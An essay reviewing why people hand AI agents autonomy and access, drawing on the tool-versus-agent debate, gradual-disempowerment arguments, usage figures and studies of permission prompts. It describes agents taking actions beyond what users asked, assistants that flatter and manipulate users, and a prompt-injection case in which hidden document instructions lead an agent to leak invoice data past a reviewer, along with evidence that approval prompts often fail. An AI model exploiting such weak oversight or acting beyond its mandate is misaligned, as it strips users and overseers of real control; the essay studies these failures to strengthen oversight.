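Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, disputed the claim that software normally suggests actions rather than taking them. A computer does not ask permission to reallocate its memory, and a car does not ask before it changes the fuel mix. People notice the software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. Yudkowsky argued that in most cases designers leave people out of the decision because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little.

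Some of these examples are weak evidence about powerful AI. Engineers can test memory allocation thoroughly, for example, and most mistakes do little harm. High-frequency trading is a better comparison, because a firm can lose a lot of money before anyone steps in.

Yudkowsky also doubted that showing a plan to a person would always keep that person in charge. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, its users might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to take the plan on faith. He admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

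Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. In today's agents, an approval prompt puts a person between them. But he gave weaker reasons to expect that developers and users would keep the person there when it was easier not to. An AI that only answers questions also has a political advantage. The oracle paper notes that groups with opposing values would disagree about what goals an autonomous AI should have, but could all agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

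### Why users would prefer an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that people would hand over access without being manipulated. The argument starts from what customers want. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks which stock to buy wants the profit. Advice leaves them with work to do, so an agent that did the work would be worth more to them.

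Human review also slows a system down. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with several steps. If the review takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, improving the program can at most double its speed.

So a company gains more from removing the human as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a reply to a customer and an employee takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If a better AI needs one minute, dropping the check doubles the speed. If it needs one second, the company could answer 61 times as fast without the check.

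Once one company drops the check, its rivals must either do the same or accept slower service and higher costs. They don't need to believe that unsupervised agents are a good idea in general. Gwern adds that people's preferences differ, so some will choose agents whatever the majority thinks.

Human review may also become less valuable. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. People who stop doing a task lose the skill to check it, and they check a tool less as they come to trust it.

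Gwern's second argument is that agents give better answers as well as getting more done. An AI that can choose which data to examine, search the internet or run an experiment will often learn more than one limited to a fixed set of data. An agent can also choose to only answer, so it should be able to match any tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. Even someone who only wanted advice would therefore have a reason to give the AI access.

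A tool AI might even recommend that its owner give it more access. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks such an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. If the advice were honest, an owner who followed it would be giving the AI more access without being manipulated.

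Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The strength of that pressure should depend on how much damage mistakes do and who bears the loss. A bank that has to cover every wrong transfer may find that a slow human check costs less than the errors it prevents. The economic argument for agents is more convincing where errors are small and easy to reverse, or where somebody other than the user bears the loss. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes similar pressure today, saying that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

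### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed modern version of the drift argument concerns whole societies. Kulveit et al. (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through many small changes. This could happen without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

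People have some influence over institutions that depend on their work. As AI systems outcompete people at that work, those institutions need people less and have less reason to serve their interests. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labor, for example, has less incentive to look after them. These effects can reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and culture affects how people vote and spend. Kulveit et al. think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

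*Who’s in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with other people who work with AI. At that stage, an employee who refuses to connect an assistant to the company's files may fall behind a colleague who agrees.

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue what people want from it, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Even if nobody earned wages, it argues, humans would still receive income from the capital they owned and could tax whatever the AIs earned. Their spending would determine which cultural products succeeded. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers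 whether they were about to lose control, and coordinate to prevent it. The post's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a good argument that some humans would keep power, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because under the post's prediction only a small fraction of people would own the capital. That outcome resembles Kaczynski's other possibility, in which an elite controls the machines.

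The post also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. Kulveit et al. warn that people might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". The post calls this a reasonable view if the AI is aligned and more competent, and compares leaving humans in charge to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions. On this view, the danger is handing power to an AI that doesn't meet those conditions, so it matters a great deal whether people can tell if theirs does.

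In the strongest version of the scenario, companies sell slightly misaligned assistants that flatter users and manipulate them into using the product more. Customers increasingly don't want to know about the risks and come to prefer assistants that play them down. The scenario combines manipulation with convenience. The assistants need not seek power for themselves, because the companies profit from the extra use.

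Critics also doubt that people would let a slow loss of power continue. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will understand the problem better as it develops and have powerful AI to help them respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out protest, political conflict and other reactions that might slow or reverse the process. Jedlička draws on a history of military technology to argue that an invention creates an option but people decide whether to use it. The historical cases show that current trends do not reliably predict the future, but not that a backlash against AI would come in time.

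Resistance also has to be practical by the time people attempt it. A company that regrets removing human review a year later can probably bring back employees who remember how to do the work. After twenty years, it might have to train new reviewers from scratch while its competitors carry on without human review.

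## How much access do people give AI agents today?

Gwern argued that people would stop reviewing an AI's actions because reviewing slowed them down. Usage records now show how often they stop, at least among programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

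Most of the records belong to the companies that sell the agents. These records contain much more information about whether an agent acts without asking permission than about which files and accounts it can access.

### Approval settings in Claude Code

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people use Claude Code's approval prompts. The first, from the February study, covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The second, from Anthropic's August product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), covers the settings that users had chosen. Some figures count users, while others count sessions or turns. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

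| What Anthropic measured | Population and date | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | Users with fewer than 50 sessions, late 2025 to early 2026 | Sessions | About 20% |
| Full auto-approval | Users who had reached 750 sessions, same period | Sessions | Over 40% |
| Interruptions by the user | Users with about 10 sessions, same period | Turns | 5% |
| Interruptions by the user | Experienced users, same period | Turns | About 9% |
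| Prompts already off at the start | Interactive use, reported August 2026 | Sessions | 25% |
| Had ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Claude Code users, reported August 2026 | Users | 62% |
| Had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 | Users | 49.5% |

Prompts were the default at the time, so users had to choose auto-approval. Anthropic interprets the rise from 20% to over 40% as trust building gradually. However, the figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left. The figures therefore don't show how much any one person changed.

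Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic suggests this is because they stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching works well for code edits, which the user can undo, but is a weaker safeguard against a command that deletes a folder before anyone can react.

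The 62% figure from August groups people who clicked "don't ask again" once with people who turn off every prompt. Standing rules are more informative because they stay in force. They apply to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do almost anything the user could do. Some users allow every shell command. Many more allow any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. A Python script can delete files or send them over the internet, so Anthropic considers the interpreter rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

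Anthropic puts the two groups at 5% and 43% but doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, about 48% have a rule that permits almost anything. If they are shares of only the users who have written a rule, about 24% do. The proportion of users with any such rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of them may not realize how much they have allowed. For example, a developer tired of approving the same Python test may have wanted to allow only that test.

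In its August post, Anthropic argues that approval prompts work badly, noting that users approve 97% of them, and that its automated replacement is safer. That gave the company a reason to publish striking figures, although the figures come from usage records rather than users' memories.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, analyzed more than 18,000 Claude configuration files that developers had left in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 20% of them let the agent delete files without restriction and 14.5% let it run any Python code, according to TechIntelPro. UpGuard's press release described the 20% as one in five developers, but the company counted files, and one developer can have several. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, according to UpGuard, so those who publish them may be less careful than average.

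Claude Code's longest unattended runs have grown too. The median turn has stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models only partly explain the increase.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. An instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more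 than a hundred.

Users whom the model rated as experts in their task got about twelve actions per instruction, while novices got about five. People who delegate more at a time therefore tend to understand the work better, so ignorance is a poor general explanation for high autonomy. The study left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the share that people supervise least.

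Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's paid individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode also sets aside rules that would allow any code to run. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans.

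Under the new default, an agent works mostly without asking for permission, even if the user never opens the settings. In future usage figures, a session without permission prompts will therefore no longer be evidence that the user turned them off or that nothing checked the agent's actions.

### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a competing agent called Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes when Codex asks for approval. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access. It asks the user only before going beyond those limits. Users who find these requests tiresome can switch to Full Access mode, which removes the limits. Since April 2026 they have also been able to choose Auto-review,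 in which a separate AI agent decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where it did not need approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, employees would have had to answer all 720 requests.

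A sandbox lets people give an agent much autonomy without much access. An agent that acts 9,280 times without asking, but cannot reach the internet or change files outside one folder, has less power than one that asks twice and then logs in to a company's servers, so we can't compare the two companies' products by counting permission prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff had also loosened the limits by allowing all commands beginning with "python". They give no percentage, and no equivalent figure for users outside the company. Anthropic found the same kind of rule among its customers.

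In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, published by OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) looked at everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex during a 28-day period. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organizational accounts and almost all of OpenAI's workers. Most ChatGPT users had therefore given Codex no access. Still, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. ChatGPT can also take some actions, and 21.9% of its turns in one week of June used at least one external tool.

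The newer users are less likely to be programmers. The Next Web reported that non-developers made up about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users, and that OpenAI had added plugins for 62 business applications. Each plugin could give the agent access to a company's data, but the number of plugins available doesn't measure how many customers connect them.

People are also giving Codex larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model made the time estimates, so they are rough. Large tasks give people a reason to turn off approval prompts, because an agent that has to wait for approval cannot work through the night. But large tasks don't necessarily require wide access, since an agent could spend hours rewriting a program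 while confined to one folder.

### What developers report about their own habits

Records of settings don't show how closely people read the prompts they still receive. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about this in August and September 2026. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

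Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not much more careful than others about checking its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of review catch different problems. Reading the finished code can reveal a bug, but it won't necessarily reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

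Many of the same developers took precautions. Wu and colleagues found that 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited what it did. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards. More than half of all respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, usually to correct its work. 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

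Survey respondents also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If everyone followed least privilege, we would expect the activity to matter more. Personal habit seems to have a large influence on how much freedom developers give agents, although the remaining 70.3% of the variation may include adjustments that individual developers make from one activity to another.

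Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, and they discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had filled in the survey suspiciously fast. They also did not ask whether people had set rules to approve some actions automatically, so a developer who had allowed all Python commands in advance could truthfully report reading every remaining permission prompt carefully.

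Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat more cautious group in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. In response to another question, 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

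The respondents were much readier to grant some kinds of access than others:

| Type of access | Response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% more likely to grant |
| Access with a clearly limited scope | 81.3% more likely to grant |
| Deleting files | 69.2% less likely to grant, 23.4% would never grant |
| Administrator ("root") access | 56.1% would never grant |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% would never grant |
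| Sensitive data | 61.7% would never grant |

People may be less strict in practice than they expect to be. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who could set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the users had requested, and the users had personally approved 133 of them.

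### OpenClaw and other agents outside programming

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists what it needs to act for its user: login details for the user's accounts, local files, third-party plugins and keys for the AI services it runs on. With these it can work across email, calendars, web services and shell commands. After the user has set it up, it can also extend its abilities by installing "skills" (packages of instructions and sometimes programs) or by modifying its own code.

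The best evidence on how people use this access comes from a September 2026 study of Reddit posts, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts and comments written between late January and late April 2026. They used an AI model to find first-person accounts of using OpenClaw, then to label what mattered to each writer and whether OpenClaw had delivered it. This left 73,093 posts for analysis.

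In posts about what OpenClaw could do by itself, Ma and colleagues found that users kept extending its access. One person with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web. Another was arranging for it to have a phone number and a debit card. The model classified users as getting what they wanted in 77.3% of the posts in this group. The users in these examples had thought of something more OpenClaw could do and were trying to make that possible, and nothing suggests that it had asked for the access.

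About a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. The model classified only 44.4% of these posts as cases where the writer got what they wanted. The risk writers described was usually the access they had granted rather than damage that had already happened. One writer was afraid to connect OpenClaw to a company's data. Another warned that OpenClaw's default configuration left the administrator controls open to anyone who found the computer's internet address. In that case, the user had installed the software but had not knowingly granted the access.

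Other users set firm limits. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, and another let it draft messages but required a human to approve each one before it was sent. Users rarely complained about such checks when they came before or after the work, but they objected more when OpenClaw interrupted a task to ask about something they thought they had already approved. One asked how to stop these requests and assumed the setup must be wrong.

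The study doesn't report what share of users gave OpenClaw their email password. It counts posts, so one enthusiastic user can appear many times. People who post about a new assistant are also probably keener on it than those who don't. The finding that users expanded OpenClaw's access comes from a close reading of 40 such posts, not from a count of permissions. This is good evidence that some people freely give it more access, but a poor basis for estimating how many do.

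OpenClaw's users also differ from the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey, most of whom said they would never give an agent access to their email. People who feel that way have little reason to install OpenClaw, since handling email is one of its main attractions. So how much access agents have depends partly on who chooses to use them.

Research on browser agents and office assistants has often measured what people use them for. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Perplexity's browser agent, which people used for tasks including shopping, travel and learning. Buying something normally requires an account or a payment card, so some users probably gave the agent more access than it needed to read web pages. But a list of tasks can't confirm this, because the agent may have found a product and left the user to pay.

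Johnston and colleagues also describe a 2025 field experiment in which workers received an AI tool integrated with email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email. Employers make much of the decision about what such a tool can access, and a worker may never be asked for permission to read their email.

### Evidence that people keep limits in place

The February study also contains the best evidence that people limit what agents can do. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on its models, and used Claude to assess each one from the surrounding text. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a human appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions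 looked irreversible.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For example, the text might include a customer's message because the agent was sorting complaints, even though the customer wasn't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also miss some human involvement, since a business may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

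Humans were also less often involved in harder work. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent takes one every 125 actions on average, and the sample contains about 8,000. Sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, so many of these were presumably harmless. Because the percentages count actions, agents that take many small steps, such as programming agents that repeatedly edit the same files, get more weight. The share of agents that can do something irreversible could be much higher than 0.8%.

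Anthropic argues that, overall, people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It points to tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and an AI may work much faster. At Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

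These comparisons are good evidence that people were not using all of the models' abilities, but weaker evidence that more autonomy would have been safe. A model that completes half of its five-hour tasks fails at the other half, and a test with no real-world consequences doesn't measure the damage a failure could do. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer.

Organizations can impose limits that individual users cannot remove. The sample settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* require Codex to stay inside its sandbox, so employees could not switch to Full Access. Employers can also use central settings to reduce the number of approval prompts. Garner Health, a customer described in Anthropic's August post, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production use tended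 to be simple and under human supervision.

### Why the figures do not measure excess

None of these studies compares an agent's access with what its task required. Approval settings don't show how much an agent can reach, so counting them can mislead about how careful a developer is. A developer who turns off every prompt may be running the agent on a spare machine that holds a copy of the code and no passwords, while another who approves each action by hand may have given the agent an administrator's login to the company's database. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some of the auto-approval in Anthropic's records may come from isolated setups.

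Rules that allow any command come closest to showing that people give agents more access than they need, because few tasks require every possible command. But even these rules may have a practical justification, since an agent that writes and tests new scripts all day can't work from a list of scripts that the user approved in advance. The user could put the agent in a sandbox instead of relying on such a list, but the published figures don't show how many people with broad rules had done so.

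A more direct measure would compare the permissions an agent held over several months with the ones it used. If an assistant could send email for half a year and never did, it probably didn't need that permission. But an agent that restores backups may rarely use its access and still need it in an emergency, and an agent may use a permission for something nobody asked it to do. Someone who understood the task would have to judge these cases.

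The totals also don't show why a user changed a setting. Someone who turned off approval prompts may have been impatient, or the agent may have just recommended it.

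## Why do people approve so much when nobody is manipulating them?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An agent might get a rate like that because it is persuasive, because it asks only for sensible things, or because its users have stopped reading the prompts.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a user is careful or careless. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 97 are safe and three are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only the three dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses three requests at random has the same approval rate but will usually approve all three dangerous ones.

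Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

However, users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Someone who dislikes the layout of a proposed web page can send the plan back, then rightly approve every command needed to build the new version. We would therefore expect some gap between how often users reject plans and how often they reject commands, even if they read every prompt. Testing whether they do read them requires showing them a request they ought to refuse.

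### The test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

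| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the testers would have stopped only six commands that the check missed. Willison noted that the check alone would still have let about 11% through.

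The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people supervising AI agents. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, though, because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

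A catch rate of 13.6% gives poor protection when an agent makes more than one dangerous request. If a user's decisions are independent, the chance of catching two out of two is 0.136 × 0.136, or about 1.8%. But one person's decisions are probably related. In the most extreme case, 13.6% of people would catch every dangerous command and everyone else would catch none, so the chance of catching both would be 13.6%. Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment can't show how closely one person's decisions are related. Either way, at least one of the two requests would get through more than 86% of the time.

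The low catch rate also suggests that most everyday refusals have little to do with danger. If users refused only dangerous commands and caught 13.6% of them, a 3% refusal rate would mean that about 22% of all requests were dangerous, which is hard to believe. More likely, users mostly refuse commands that would do the job the wrong way.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little reason to protect it. A developer might approve a command in a test environment that they would refuse on a computer full of their own work. But people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones because they recognized the danger or would have refused just as many safe ones. The experiment is good evidence that many people will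 approve a plainly dangerous command without any persuasion, but it doesn't measure how often developers do so in their real work.

### Repeated prompts

The simplest explanation for the testers' decline is that people pay less attention when they answer the same kind of question over and over. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice their own habits changing. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another still read each request and found it exhausting.

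Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too, and is usually right. But the same experience makes them less likely to notice the harmful command that the prompts are meant to catch.

People behaved like this long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the older research. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. More encouragingly, 2013 research on browser security warnings found that a warning's design made a large difference to whether people heeded it.

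### Prompts that don't show the consequences

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?"

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine because many Python projects include a file with that name, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The user would have to read and understand the file to know what they were approving.

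Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The others described either a successful demonstration of an attack or a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The researchers traced each report to one or more causes, which included problems with the user's review in 105 reports, errors by the AI model in 168, and weaknesses in the software around the model in 218.

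Of the 105, 80 involved auto-approval, 31 involved prompts that gave too little information, and some involved both. Zhong and colleagues think people turn on auto-approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

These numbers don't show how much auto-approval raises the risk. Auto-approval played a part in 28% of the reports, but 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off, so we might see a similar share even if it made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and may not mention the writer's settings. People also have more reason to report a deleted folder than a week without problems.

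Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts lead to better decisions. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this last step can't tell that the file contains more than summary totals.

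Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
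| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they were given more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The volunteers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding job and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that people check requests less closely when few are dangerous.

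Clear prompts don't always stop people from giving an agent more than its task requires. Yan's 113 participants saw prompts that stated in plain language what a simulated assistant would do, to whom and with what consequences. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to approve each action individually allowed 40% of those seven. People allowed 46% when an automated reviewer handled some of the other actions. Those who had set rules in advance allowed 67% of the ones their rules left to them.

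Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Of the people who approved every action separately, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a traveler might well be glad of it. In the same group, 35% let the assistant read private messages that it did not need, which is harder to explain. They may have thought the messages would be useful, or seen no risk because the simulation used no real accounts.

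### Time pressure

People use agents to save time, and reading prompts uses up some of the time saved. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that stopping to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test whether the result worked and ship it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

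The better prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would make this problem worse. A developer answering 100 prompts a day at the speeds measured would spend about 27 minutes on short descriptions, but 55 minutes on prompts that stated the combined effect. The volunteers also rated the more informative prompts as considerably more demanding. A company could reduce the time and effort by saving detailed prompts for the most serious actions, if it could identify those actions in advance.

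Approving each action also requires the user to be present. Anthropic's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that a user can't start a large task and walk away when every file change and command needs approval.

### Trust built by good results

In the same survey, 31.8% of practitioners said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 57.0% said they were more willing to give permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. An interviewee in another study said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

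*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

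Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong kind. In one task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same size would, because the total should be zero.

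Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that spending more time leads to better results, since fixing a defect also takes time. Beginners dealt with 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers dealt with 57%.

Visible mistakes seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had obviously failed on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since that failure. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can be enough to restore misplaced trust.

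Dissanayake and colleagues studied faulty code, not requests for access, and someone who is good at judging one can be bad at judging the other. But their results fit a long line of research on automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same point about lost skills as Gwern. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely and tend to accept its recommendations without looking for other evidence.

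People may extend the same trust to an agent's account of what it needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data with it. In five of them, the assistant included data that the task didn't require. Every question included a warning that it might do this.

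When participants wrongly believed that the extra data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they recognized that it was unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong. The real effect could be smaller, because some participants may have reached the same wrong conclusion on their own, and sharing imaginary data carries no risk.

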